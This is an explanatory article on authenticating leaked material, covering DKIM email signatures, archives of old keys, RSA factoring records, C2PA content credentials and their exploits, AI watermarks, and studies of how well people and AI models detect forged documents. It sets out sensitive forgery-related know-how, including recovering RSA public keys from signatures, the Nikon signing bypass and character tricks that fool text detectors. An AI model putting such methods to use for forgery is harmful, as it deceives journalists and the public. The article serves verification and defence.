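One famous email remained unproven because it had no signature that the experts could verify. It seemed to refer to Joe Biden as "the big guy" and to suggest a share for him in a business deal. The 22,000 genuine emails are only weak evidence that this one was real, since a planted forgery would also have had real mail around it. It was also a mistake to treat the unverified 83% as forged, because the lack of a verifiable signature does not make an email fake.

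The verified messages included emails from Burisma, the Ukrainian energy company on whose board Hunter Biden sat. A security firm had reported that hackers broke into Burisma before the laptop story appeared. Green and Williams thought these emails were probably authentic, but cautioned that someone who had hacked the company could have faked its signatures. They considered this much less likely at Google. A DKIM signature is therefore weaker evidence when the domain that made it is poorly secured, as a small company's may be.

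For its own reporting, the Post looked for outside confirmation as well as signatures. Swedish government records confirmed emails about office space that Hunter Biden had rented, and bank documents acquired by Senate investigators confirmed some of the financial correspondence. The newspaper also checked emails with other recipients. This can help verify a message that is unsigned on the drive, because the recipient's copy may still have its signature.

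### Green's case for publishing old keys

A year and a half before the Post published his findings, Green had argued that nobody should be able to do this kind of check. DKIM exists to stop spam, and a message usually takes minutes to arrive, so its signature only needs to hold for hours or perhaps days. Jon Callas, who co-wrote the DKIM standard, has called the lifelong proof it provides an unintended design flaw, according to Specter and colleagues.

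Journalists came to depend on these signatures anyway. In 2016, WikiLeaks displayed the signature checks beside the emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. ProPublica verified emails from one of President Trump's lawyers in 2017, and the Associated Press used the method on leaked emails in 2018 and released a tool for it. Green objects that the same proof helps blackmailers. Anyone who guesses a password gets years of private mail and a way to convince strangers that it is real, which gives people more reason to steal it.

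Green proposes that Google replace its DKIM keys every few weeks and then publish the old private keys. Anyone could then sign a message as if Gmail had sent it in 2016, so a valid signature from 2016 would not prove that an email in a mailbox stolen later was authentic. Spammers would gain nothing, since receiving servers would check new mail against the new key.

The post adds that attackers may already have stolen some old keys, which companies protect less carefully than their most valuable secrets. If so, a few people can make forgeries that everyone else will trust, and publishing the keys would end that advantage.

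*KeyForge* shortens the period during which mail remains provable. Operators can't simply change keys every hour, because they often edit DNS records by hand and other computers keep old copies of those records. Under KeyForge, the public key stays the same for a long time, and the server uses a master key to derive a separate private key for each short period. It publishes each private key after a delay long enough for delivery. The keys form a tree, so the server can publish one key higher up to reveal the keys for every period below it. In tests, KeyForge signed faster than DKIM with a 2,048-bit RSA key, the size that many servers use, and needed 42% less bandwidth per message.

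A related design, TimeForge, replaces the ordinary signature with a proof that either the sender signed the message or the prover has an official timestamp from after a set deadline. Only the sender can make such a proof before the deadline, but anybody can afterwards, so the proof is no longer evidence that the sender signed the message.

Neither basic design stops a thief who watches an account and publishes each message as it arrives. The thief could also have a trusted service timestamp the signed messages before the key is published. Green accepts this but considers it a rarer threat than a thief who copies an old mailbox. Enhanced versions of both designs let people request forged messages addressed only to themselves. An intruder with live access to an account could have requested fakes this way, so even fresh messages become less convincing.

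If Google did as Green asks, an official whose real emails leaked could call them forgeries, and the public would lose the best evidence against the denial. Green replies that the leaks so far have mostly hurt people whom many readers thought deserved it, but that a tool that rewards theft will eventually hurt others. People who want permanent signatures can add their own, but an official with something to hide won't choose to do so.

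A better reply from Specter and colleagues is that determined reporters would probably have verified the Democratic emails stolen in 2016 anyway, by comparing times and asking around. That argument was stronger before AI could make up consistent times and invent people to ask. Publishing old signing keys would also weaken ordinary people's defense against forgery. Someone confronted with a fake Gmail message can now point out that it has no valid signature. Once the key is public, the forger can add one, and readers who haven't heard that the keys were published may believe it. Easy forgery therefore strengthens the case for keeping old signatures checkable, although it does not reduce the harm when private mail is stolen.

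### Archives of old public keys

No one can check an old signature without the matching public key, and operators usually overwrite the DNS record that holds it when they change keys. DKIM doesn't require anyone to keep retired keys, so Graham could verify the 2015 email in 2020 only because people had saved copies of Google's.

ZK Email, a group that builds tools on email signatures, set out to archive these keys. DNS does not let anyone list all of a domain's keys, so an archivist has to know each selector in advance. Volunteers supplied selectors from their own inboxes, and the group added others from public lists and large leaks. It then tried the selectors on a million popular websites, which took a few days and cost $360. By October 2024 the archive had about a million keys, and a program checked the domains contributed by volunteers for new keys every day.

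The group can also recover some public keys that nobody saved. In RSA, the system that most DKIM keys use, a public key consists of a large number *n* and a small number *e*. A server turns the hash of a message into a number *m* and computes a signature *s* such that *s*ᵉ leaves the remainder *m* when divided by *n*, so *s*ᵉ − *m* is a multiple of *n*. With two messages signed with the same key, anyone can compute two such multiples and their largest common divisor, which is *n* or a small multiple of it.

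In a toy example with *e* = 3, one message has *m* = 5 and *s* = 14, and another has *m* = 7 and *s* = 28. Then 14³ − 5 = 2,739 and 28³ − 7 = 21,945. The largest number that divides both is 33, which is the missing *n*. ZK Email recovered many old Gmail keys with this method.

A recovered key is weaker evidence than one copied from DNS at the time. A forger could create a key, sign two fake Gmail messages with it and let the archive "recover" it. Reporters should therefore want the two messages to come from unrelated mailboxes, and neither from the leak. Even for keys copied from DNS, users have to trust the archive, since most DNS records are unsigned. ZK Email timestamps its entries, so users can at least see that a key was in the archive before a leak appeared. Several independent archives would be better still, because a forger would have to corrupt all of them.

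### Keys that computers can break

The number *n* in an RSA key is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds them can work out the private key and sign messages as the mail server. How long it takes to find the primes depends mostly on the length of *n* in bits.

In 2012 the mathematician Zachary Harris found that Google signed its email with a 512-bit key. He cracked the key within 72 hours, according to Virus Bulletin's *Weak cryptography keys allow others to add valid DKIM signatures* (2012), and sent the company's founders a forged email. Google and others switched to 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit keys. By the end of 2024, researchers could crack a 512-bit DKIM key on a rented server for about 8 euros, according to heise's *Emails*.

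Longer keys are now being factored too. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number from an old public challenge, on 19 September 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can multiply them to confirm the result. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used the AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). This was an engineering advance based on existing mathematics. The figures in the table come from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, except for the last estimate, which is the product of two of the site's numbers.

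| Number | Length | Factored | Computing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | about 2,700 processor-core years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 bits | no public result | perhaps 900 GPU-years |

With 10,000 GPUs, 900 GPU-years of work would take about a month and, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, cost roughly $16 million. The estimate could be well off, because it extrapolates from a formula that leaves out practical obstacles such as memory. But it is consistent with Weis's view that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets, as reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

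Once one key is broken, breaking more could take much less work. In November 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a way to share part of the work among many 1,024-bit keys. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the shared preparation would take about as much work as breaking one key, and each key after that about a thirtieth as much. Breaking a hundred keys would then take little more work than breaking four separately. Nobody has built this yet, and the saving is theoretical. If the method works, an archive of old public keys would help journalists but also give attackers a convenient list of targets.

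The same group made forging a 1,024-bit RSA signature without factoring the key take 3.5 times less computation. The threat to email is limited because the attacker must first get the signing device to process about four billion chosen inputs, and the method does not apply to a device that computes the hash itself, as a mail server normally does. Schneier (2026) points out in *New Attack Against RSA* that the original version also worked only on signatures without the standard padding.

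Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2,048-bit keys remain safe from these methods. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as breaking RSA-896.

### How many old emails this affects

In data going back to 2013, DKIM keys of 2,048 bits first outnumbered 1,024-bit ones in 2021, by about two to one, according to *most dkim keys seen in 2021 were 2k rsa* (2022). Leaks often contain mail that is five or ten years old, so many of the signatures journalists want to check date from when the shorter keys were more common.

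Short keys were still widespread in 2024. The researchers who broke the 512-bit key had surveyed a million popular domains in the middle of that year and found DKIM records for about 475,000 of them. Almost half of the keys were 1,024 bits or shorter. Only 1,726 were shorter than 1,024 bits, according to SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*, so nearly all of the weaker half had exactly 1,024. Another survey, *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, found that most DKIM keys were 1,024 bits long.

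These surveys count keys or domains, so a shop that sends ten emails a day counts as much as a provider that sends millions. The share of old messages signed with short keys could therefore be much higher or lower than half. A reporter can instead easily read a key's length from the public key itself, and that length should appear beside any claim that an email passed the DKIM test.

These keys were a reasonable choice by the standards of the time. DKIM's rules required at least 1,024 bits for long-lived keys, as the security centre CERT/CC noted in a warning about shorter ones. Each key only had to remain secure until the mail arrived and the server stopped signing with it. Green recalled in a 2025 online discussion with jgrahamc that some people saw weak keys as an advantage, because a signature that could soon be forged would not be lasting proof.

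### Why an earlier copy keeps its value

An attacker who breaks a key can sign new messages with old dates. Suppose a company signed its email with a 1,024-bit key from 2013 to 2017. Someone who factors that key in 2027 could have a language model write a thousand emails in the chief executive's style, date them to 2015 and sign them all. Every forgery would pass the DKIM check, but so would a genuine 2015 email that first appeared in 2027, so a reporter couldn't tell them apart by the signature alone.

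The signature does not immediately become worthless, because few people can spend millions of dollars on a forgery, and a reporter may have good reasons to think that a particular source is not one of them. If the chance that a forger had the key is 1%, a valid signature can still multiply the odds that an email is genuine by almost 100. That chance could be far higher for a leak that would help a government or a very large company. This is an uneven version of what Green wanted. The owner of the mailbox can claim that real emails are forged, but only the richest attackers can make forgeries, and they have no reason to announce that they can.

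A signed email is much stronger evidence if someone can show that they held a copy before the key could be broken. WikiLeaks published the Podesta emails in 2016, when nobody had publicly factored an RSA challenge number longer than 768 bits. To fake a 1,024-bit signature in that collection without stealing the key, a forger would have had to factor a 1,024-bit RSA key, which nobody had publicly done even ten years later. An intelligence agency might have been able to do that, or might have stolen the key, but later progress in factoring does not make either more likely. Anyone can compare a message that turns up today with the copy WikiLeaks posted.

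The earlier copy can be private. A newsroom can compute the hash of a complete email, including its headers and signature, and have an independent service record the hash and the time. The hash reveals nothing about the message, but it can later show that this exact file existed on that date. This would also protect a collection if a provider published its old private keys. The hash has to be recorded before the key becomes breakable or public, so newsrooms that hold unpublished mail signed with 1,024-bit keys have good reason to do it now.

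## Marks attached when a file is made

Timestamping a hash works for unsigned memos and spreadsheets as well as for signed email, but it proves only that the file existed by a certain date. Two newer marks provide more information. Content credentials record the camera or program that made a file and any later edits, and watermarks identify the output of some AI generators. These marks are easy to add to a new file, but most files in a leak are years old, and the people who made them weren't thinking about verification.

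### Dating a file by its hash

A timestamping service adds the time to the hash it receives, signs the two together and returns the result. Anyone with the file can check that result later. A dishonest service could backdate an entry, so some services also put the hashes into a public ledger such as Bitcoin's. Many independent computers keep copies of the ledger, and nobody can rewrite it without being noticed.

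One timestamp can cover an entire mass release. Software hashes every file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left to timestamp. Changing any file changes that final hash. The holder can later show that a particular memo was in the collection, without revealing the other files, by publishing the memo and one neighbouring hash from each level. Anyone can then use these to recompute the final hash. Each level halves the number of hashes, so proving that one file belonged to a collection of 11.5 million, the size of the Panama Papers, takes only 24 neighbouring hashes.

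A timestamp makes later changes to a collection detectable. If the officer who secured the Damascus Dossier photographs had timestamped a hash of the hard drive's contents that day, NDR could have ruled out changes by the third parties who passed the photographs on, though the officer could still have altered them before creating the hash.

Forgers can use timestamps too. Suppose a forger wants a memo that seems to predict a company's quarterly loss. The forger uses a script to write 1,000 versions with different figures, timestamps them all, and, once the company announces its results, publishes only the version that matches. The timestamp is valid, and the memo looks like the work of an insider. Reporters avoid this problem if they register the hash themselves when the files arrive, because they know how many versions they received.

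### What content credentials record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for content credentials. Its supporters include Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. A camera that follows the standard attaches a manifest to each picture. The manifest contains statements about the device, the time and the settings, along with a hash of the picture. The camera signs the manifest with a private key.

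A certificate authority, a body that vouches for keys, confirms that the key belongs to a particular kind of camera or program. Checking software looks for that authority on a list of trusted authorities. According to C2PA's security guidance, trust therefore rests on the identity of the device or software that signed the record. When someone crops the picture, an editing program can add to the signed record. Google says its Photos app does this for both ordinary and AI edits.

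Certificates expire, so a checker also needs to know that the camera signed the picture while its certificate was valid. Google (2025) describes how its Pixel phones timestamp pictures offline. The phone keeps a second clock, which the user can't adjust, in a secure area. It sets this clock from a trusted source when online, then uses it to timestamp pictures for as long as the phone stays on.

A valid manifest is good evidence that a particular device captured the picture and that nobody has secretly changed it since. It is much weaker evidence of what was in front of the lens. A camera pointed at a high-quality screen will sign a photograph of whatever the screen shows. If a source photographs a forged memo, the credentials will correctly show that the photograph is authentic, even though the memo is forged.

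### Cameras and keys that failed

In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to Nikon Rumors, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture that no camera had taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he used AI to generate an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and inserted it into the structure of a real Nikon file, using a second camera that lacked C2PA. He then used the first camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines pictures, and the camera signed the result. This was worse than photographing a screen, because the signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image.

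Nikon suspended the service, which only stopped new users from installing certificates. The company then said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Owners who had used the feature honestly also lost their proof. Revocation works only if checking software looks for it, and heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that other checking sites still accepted the false images.

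The problems extended beyond Nikon. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examined version 2.2 of the standard and software that follows it. It found that approved checkers accepted manifests signed with certificates already known to be compromised, and that different checkers gave conflicting results for the same file. An attacker could alter a trusted timestamp or change parts of a file that the hash leaves out. The coalition's certification programme approved products without a technical review. Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard now include some of the study's proposed fixes.

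Signing keys are also at risk when they are stored on ordinary computers. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-48295* describes a flaw in Adobe's content credentials software that could let a remote attacker read the keys without logging in. An attacker with a key could sign a fake as the key's owner without needing a camera.

MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that Apple signs earlier, with the phone's main sensor signing its own data at the moment of capture. Apple's servers then turn that data into a reference image that works like a digital negative. A picture grafted in afterwards, like the pug, should lack the sensor's signature. 9to5Mac found in a test version that Apple may withdraw past authentications from a sensor it believes has been compromised, which would affect far fewer honest users than Nikon's recall. But the feature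 is off by default, and photos taken in the normal camera mode can't be authenticated this way later.

### Credentials that never reach the reader

Even when a camera signs correctly, the credentials often disappear before the picture reaches its audience. Schellmann and colleagues describe one news organisation that adopted C2PA early. Its program for importing pictures stripped the manifests until the newsroom persuaded the vendor to fix it. When the archive moved to the cloud, staff feared that the new version was stripping them too, and had to run tests to confirm that it wasn't. The manifests now survive inside the organisation, but its publishing system doesn't support them and removes them before readers see the pictures.

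Readers must therefore trust the newsroom's account of a chain of custody that the technology was meant to let them check. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that another long-established organisation decided not to join because it regarded its own name as the credential and thought a second one might weaken it. That choice is reasonable for a famous newspaper, but less so for a small one little known outside its own readership.

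Social media platforms strip the data too. According to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*, in April 2026 a picture on Instagram or X reached viewers with no verifiable provenance, even if the camera had signed it. Anyone can also remove credentials deliberately. A tester at Android Authority easily removed them from Pixel 10 pictures, but basic attempts to fake them failed.

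Missing credentials are therefore almost no evidence that a picture is forged. If 2% of genuine pictures online still have valid credentials and no forgeries do, then 98% of genuine pictures and all forgeries lack them. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so finding no credentials multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 0.98.

### Watermarks from AI generators

Makers of AI generators add watermarks to their output so that fakes can be detected. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can. Since the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive screenshots, resizing and compression, which normally destroy a manifest. Annie Lab (2025) notes that Google also uses SynthID for audio, video and text.

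A text generator has to hide the pattern in its choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. In a simplified version, a secret function gives each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, depending on the words before it. About half the words in ordinary writing will score 1. The generator slightly favours words that score 1, so they make up perhaps 60% of its text. A detector that knows the function counts them.

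The count is reliable only for long texts. In a 25-word note, 60% is 15 words, and ordinary writing would score that high by chance about one time in five. In a 1,000-word text, the chance is less than one in a billion. Invoices and standard contracts are hard to mark even when they are long, because the generator has little choice of words. A forger can also have a different program rewrite the text. *C2PA only works if everything is signed* refers to an earlier essay arguing that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove, which seems right for a forger who expects a check.

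The European Union's AI Act requires AI-generated content to carry a watermark or signed metadata. This should increase the number of marked files, but a forger can choose a generator that doesn't comply, such as an open model with the watermark switched off.

Finding a watermark can be much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of fake images carry a detectable watermark, and that the detector wrongly finds one in 1 of every 10,000 genuine photographs. Finding a watermark then multiplies the odds that the image is fake by 6,000, while finding none multiplies the odds that it is genuine by only 2.5. If forgers learn to avoid generators that add watermarks, so that only 1% of fakes carry one, the 2.5 falls to about 1.01, and finding no watermark is almost no evidence that an image is genuine.

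### The McConnell photographs

On 7 July 2026, when Senator Mitch McConnell had been out of public view for weeks after going to hospital, an account on X posted a picture that appeared to show him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran it through OpenAI's checking tool, which found a SynthID watermark. OpenAI had joined Google's scheme only in May, according to TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, so the same picture might have carried no such mark two months earlier. The TNW article also reports that the mark survived as people passed screenshots around X and Reddit.

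On 12 July McConnell's office released a real photograph of him in a rehabilitation centre with his wife, Elaine Chao. People on social media said it was AI-generated or taken in 2023. The forensic researchers Matthew Stamm and Hany Farid examined the picture separately for PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, and neither found signs of AI. Tools from OpenAI and Google found no watermark. A genuine photograph would produce these results, but so would a fake from a generator that adds no watermark, if the fake was good enough to pass the two experts' tests.

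The newspaper in McConnell's hand did more to date the picture. It matched the sports page of that day's Washington Post, so nobody could have finished the picture before that page existed, and the office's release shows that the picture existed by the end of the day. A hash timestamp can show only the latest time a file could have been made. Someone could still have pasted the page into an older photograph, although Stamm and Farid found no sign of that.

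One user posted a sharp close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled text, as evidence that the picture was fake. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, enlarged the same part of the picture and got only a blur. The version on X was 713 by 660 pixels, too small for the newsprint to be legible. An AI enhancement tool had invented the letters. People can discredit a genuine leaked scan in the same way, by enhancing it with AI until it looks machine-made.

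The office published a second picture on 27 July and dated it to the day before. IBTimes UK's *Mitch McConnell Health Update* (2026) reported that it had no metadata, and The Daily Beast's *Elaine Chao Accidentally Blows Up Husband’s Photo Timeline* pointed out that Chao seemed to be wearing the same clothes as in a photograph from 15 July. That is weak evidence of a false date, since people wear clothes more than once. A hash lodged on 26 July would not have answered the critics, because they said the picture was older than that. A camera with a trusted clock could have answered them, if the office had used one and released the original file.

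CBS News' *Mitch McConnell returns to Capitol Hill after monthslong absence* reported that McConnell returned to the Capitol on 14 September. His appearance showed that he was alive to doubters whom no photograph had convinced, but a leaked document can't be verified by an equivalent appearance in person.

### Why leaked documents rarely carry these marks

Content credentials can record the provenance of text as well as pictures, according to guidance from the U.S. Department of Defense. A company could sign every memo it produces, but that would give anyone who leaked a memo the same kind of proof that DKIM gives people who steal email. The companies with the most to hide therefore have good reason not to do it. Most ordinary office files have no signature, and documents from before the standard existed could not have had one.

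A signature or other mark attached to a file is lost when someone prints and scans the document, takes a screenshot of it or exports the text to another format. Leakers do this for convenience or safety, archives do it to black out names, and forgers can do it to hide an alteration. The people who changed David Satter's report posted it as screenshots, and would presumably have done the same if the original had been signed.

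Watermarks are more useful for detecting fake evidence that comes with a leak, such as a supposed whistleblower's AI-made employee badge, than for detecting fakes among the leaked documents themselves. Many people now draft real memos with AI. A watermark in such a memo would show that AI generated the words, but the manager named on it may still have sent it. An image watermark can mislead similarly if someone used AI to sharpen a genuine scan. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its articles on fake images, but advises against relying on it alone.

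### When proof of origin identifies the source

The details that make a manifest convincing can also identify the person who made the file. *C2PA Investigations* (Bray, 2025) shows a sample of real C2PA data that includes the serial number of the camera body. An investigator could search for the same number in holiday pictures the photographer had posted under their own name. Printed documents can carry the same risk, because some colour printers add faint yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing.

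Schellmann and Kshirsagar cite a warning from the human rights group WITNESS that careless use of C2PA could enable surveillance. They add that photographers going to hostile places now choose cameras without C2PA. The photographers' unsigned pictures then look less trustworthy than signed ones from a press conference, although they may matter more.

Google tried to keep the Pixel 10's signatures from identifying the photographer. The phone signs each picture with a new key that it never reuses, according to *Pixel 10 fights AI fakes with new Android photo verification tech*. Lynch and Hanna (2025) say that nobody can use the certificates to link pictures to one another or to whoever took them. This avoids a repeated serial number in the signature, but a reflection in a window or a location in the metadata can still identify the photographer. Apple's plan involves a harder compromise, because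 the company needs some way to tell which past authentications came from a faulty sensor in order to withdraw them. A source would have to trust that no court or government could obtain that information.

For emails, a zero-knowledge proof can hide much more, because it lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Suppose an employee has a signed email from a manager about destroying safety records. Software turns the DKIM check into equations and produces a proof that the employee holds a message that passes the check under the company's public key and contains a particular paragraph. Readers see the paragraph, the company's domain and the proof, but not the recipient's name or the rest of the email. ZK Email, the group that archives old DKIM keys, builds tools for this.

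This could solve a problem for newsrooms, which often can't publish an original email without exposing the source. Readers could check the quoted words instead of trusting the reporter. But the proof depends on the email's signature, so a forger with a stolen or broken key could prove false statements just as easily. Mail that never leaves a company's servers may have no signature, and the most revealing messages are often internal.

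Which words the source reveals also matters. The phrase "we will destroy the files" could come from a sentence that began "Nobody should suggest that". Readers should want at least the full paragraph, and preferably the date and any earlier message it answers, but every addition makes the source easier to find. If the manager emailed three people, the company can look up the email and will have three suspects, however good the mathematics is. If the company suspected a leak and sent each of them slightly different wording, the published paragraph will identify the source.

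A zero-knowledge proof can also help verify the source instead of the document. Someone who holds a signed message to an address at the company can prove this without revealing which address. Ring signatures, which cryptographers introduced in 2001, let an employee do something similar by combining their own private key with the public keys of, say, 100 colleagues, without the colleagues' consent or knowledge. Anyone can then confirm that one of the 101 signed, but not which one. Either method shows the reporter that the source probably works at the company, unless someone has stolen the email or the key. It doesn't authenticate any unsigned files the source supplies, because an employee can still forge a memo.

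## Tests of how well people and software detect forged documents

Most leaked files carry no signature, content credentials or watermark, so checkers have to judge them by how they look, how they read and what traces software left inside them. Recent studies have measured how well people and programs do this. Each result needs two figures: the share of forgeries caught and the false alarm rate, which is the share of genuine documents wrongly called fake. The false alarm rate matters because a program that called every document fake would catch every forgery.

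### People judging by eye

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people without forensic training the kind of photographs that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes. Each person saw ten genuine pictures and ten AI-generated ones. Excluding "unsure" responses, 64.8% of their answers were correct. They misjudged just over a third of the fakes and just over a third of the genuine pictures.

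People were too suspicious of receipts, the closest thing in the test to an office document. Participants called 70.9% of the fake receipts fake, but also 51.3% of the genuine ones. A participant's verdict of "fake" therefore multiplies the odds that a receipt is forged by only about 1.4. Across the whole test, the fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longer on the hard pictures.

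Experience may not help much either. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents edited 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms so that they seemed to belong to three invented loan applicants. The agents changed names, addresses and account numbers but not the layout or the amounts. Three freelancers who had worked in lending each reviewed one applicant's files, without knowing that any were forged.

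Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 written judgements, or 10.6%, identified a real sign of forgery. All 14 concerned numbers that should have matched, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Nobody recognised an edit by its appearance. A reviewer thought some savings statements looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements had the same shading and layout.

Three reviewers are far too few to estimate a rate for the profession, and the study included no genuine files, so it could not measure false alarms. The company behind it, Scam.ai, sells document-fraud detection. The reviewers' reasons are more informative than the 10.6%, because they show that reviewers detected forgeries by comparing numbers rather than by looking for visual flaws.

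Small edits are a particular worry for tainted leaks. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 changed totals, dates and transaction numbers in more than 3,000 receipts and forms. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, and AI models could not reliably spot them either. Tuoi Tre News' *AI's blind spot* (2025) reports a similar failure outside the laboratory. Filipinos asked a chatbot about a viral picture of a lawmaker, and it did not recognise the picture as a fake it had generated.

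Fraunhofer AISEC's *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* summarises research in which image generators could copy the overall look of an identity card but not its fine textures and security features. A check of those details would still expose the fake. This is reassuring for border control, but internal memos have no security features to check.

### Software that examines document images

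*TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 specialised detectors and three general AI models on 20,000 screenshots and pictures of paper documents, half of them fake. None was right more than 80% of the time. Text itself seems to cause much of the difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 93.3% of the ordinary scenes made by one image generator, but only 37.8% of the text-heavy images made by the same generator.

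In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) got much better results from a version of Claude Sonnet, which they tested on 935 receipts generated with GPT-4o and 300 genuine ones. This was an easier test, because GPT-4o is an old generator that often got the sums wrong. Thirty people also rated how realistic the receipts looked. In the table, a low rating from them counts as a verdict of "fake".

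| Study | Who or what judged | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 136 lay people | 65.4% | 35.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | Four AI models, average | 44.1% | 0% |
| *TextFake* | GAPL, the best detector | 76.2% | 17.5% |
| *TextFake* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 1.2% |
| *GPT4o-Receipt* | Claude Sonnet | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| *GPT4o-Receipt* | Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
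| *GPT4o-Receipt* | 30 people | 77.0% | 12.0% |

General AI models often fail to flag fake pictures, so an answer of "real" is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. The four models tested by Tan and colleagues never labelled a genuine photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose pictures were hardest to detect. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so a reporter who gets "real" from four chatbots learns little more than from asking one.

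### New generators, compression and rescanning

A forger can use a generator that did not exist when a detector's training examples were collected. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, trained a detector on photographed documents and on copies of them made with an older image model, then tested it on 13 other generation methods. It was right 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 70.2% for the best existing detector.

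The new detector's accuracy varied widely around its average. On photographed documents, it was right 99.5% of the time for one generator's edits but only 60.6% of the time for those made by Google's Nano Banana 2, where guessing would score 50%. On born-digital documents, meaning files that had never been on paper, it scored exactly 50% for Nano Banana 2's edits. This last result matters most for leaks because most modern office files are born digital.

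The best existing detector did worse than guessing in some of these tests. It was right 81.8% of the time when the Qwen editor altered photographed documents, but only 39.1% of the time when the same editor altered born-digital ones. It had probably learned what genuine pictures look like from camera images, so it misjudged clean digital pages.

Ordinary file handling can also change a detector's result. In *TextFake*, JPEG compression cut the best detector's accuracy from 79.3% to 57.1%. Simulating the wavy pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen cut it to 49.9%. Another detector, DFFreq, classified every compressed image as genuine, including the fakes. Adding random noise instead made it classify 98.8% of the genuine images as fake. If an archive compresses one batch of files and photographs another, a detector may separate the batches by how the archive handled them.

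Checkers can correct part of this problem by adjusting a detector's cutoff, the score above which it calls an image fake. Fu and colleagues calculated the cutoff that would keep false alarms at 5%. For one detector it was 0.78 on areas without text and 0.21 on areas dense with text, so a single cutoff would misjudge one or the other. With adjusted cutoffs, most detectors did better on dense text, although *TextFake* had found that they mostly did worse. A newsroom should therefore test a detector on known genuine documents of the same kind, saved in the same way, before trusting its results on a leak.

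### Detecting AI-written text

Text detectors can work well on writing untouched by AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays written before the release of ChatGPT. Both had very low false alarm rates when only the label "AI" counted as a detection. Also counting "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold.

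The detectors do worse on lightly edited text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested the same two products on research abstracts. Pangram flagged 80% of recent abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 49%. But the detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-made rewrites that had been reworked by a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing. They were therefore much more likely to flag an honest author who used AI to tidy a paragraph than a cheat who disguised AI writing.

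*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured how often detectors wrongly flag human text after it has been altered. It set nine detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human documents. After paraphrasing, one flagged 20% and another 14%, though the rates for some hardly changed. Inserting invisible characters made one detector flag 98% of the human documents, and replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets made two others flag about 70%. Copying text from a web page or running a scan through text recognition can introduce such characters, so a genuine leak may contain them.

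A memo that a detector correctly identifies as AI-written may still be genuine, since people now draft real memos with AI. In a hypothetical office, if a detector flagged 40% of genuine memos from 2026 because staff drafted them with AI, and 80% of forged ones, a flag would only double the odds that a memo was forged.

Signs of AI in a memo dated 2015 would be much more suspicious, because ChatGPT didn't exist then. But someone may have used AI to translate or clean up a genuine memo later. When AI lightly edited abstracts that dated from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%. The reporter should therefore ask for the earliest version of the file before judging the memo by its style.

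### Recognising an author by style

Authorship analysis compares a disputed text with others whose author is known. It relies largely on habits that writers rarely notice, such as punctuation and the frequency of small words. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace applied it to the *Federalist Papers*, essays urging Americans to ratify their constitution. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while James Madison hardly ever used it, which helped show that Madison had probably written the disputed essays.

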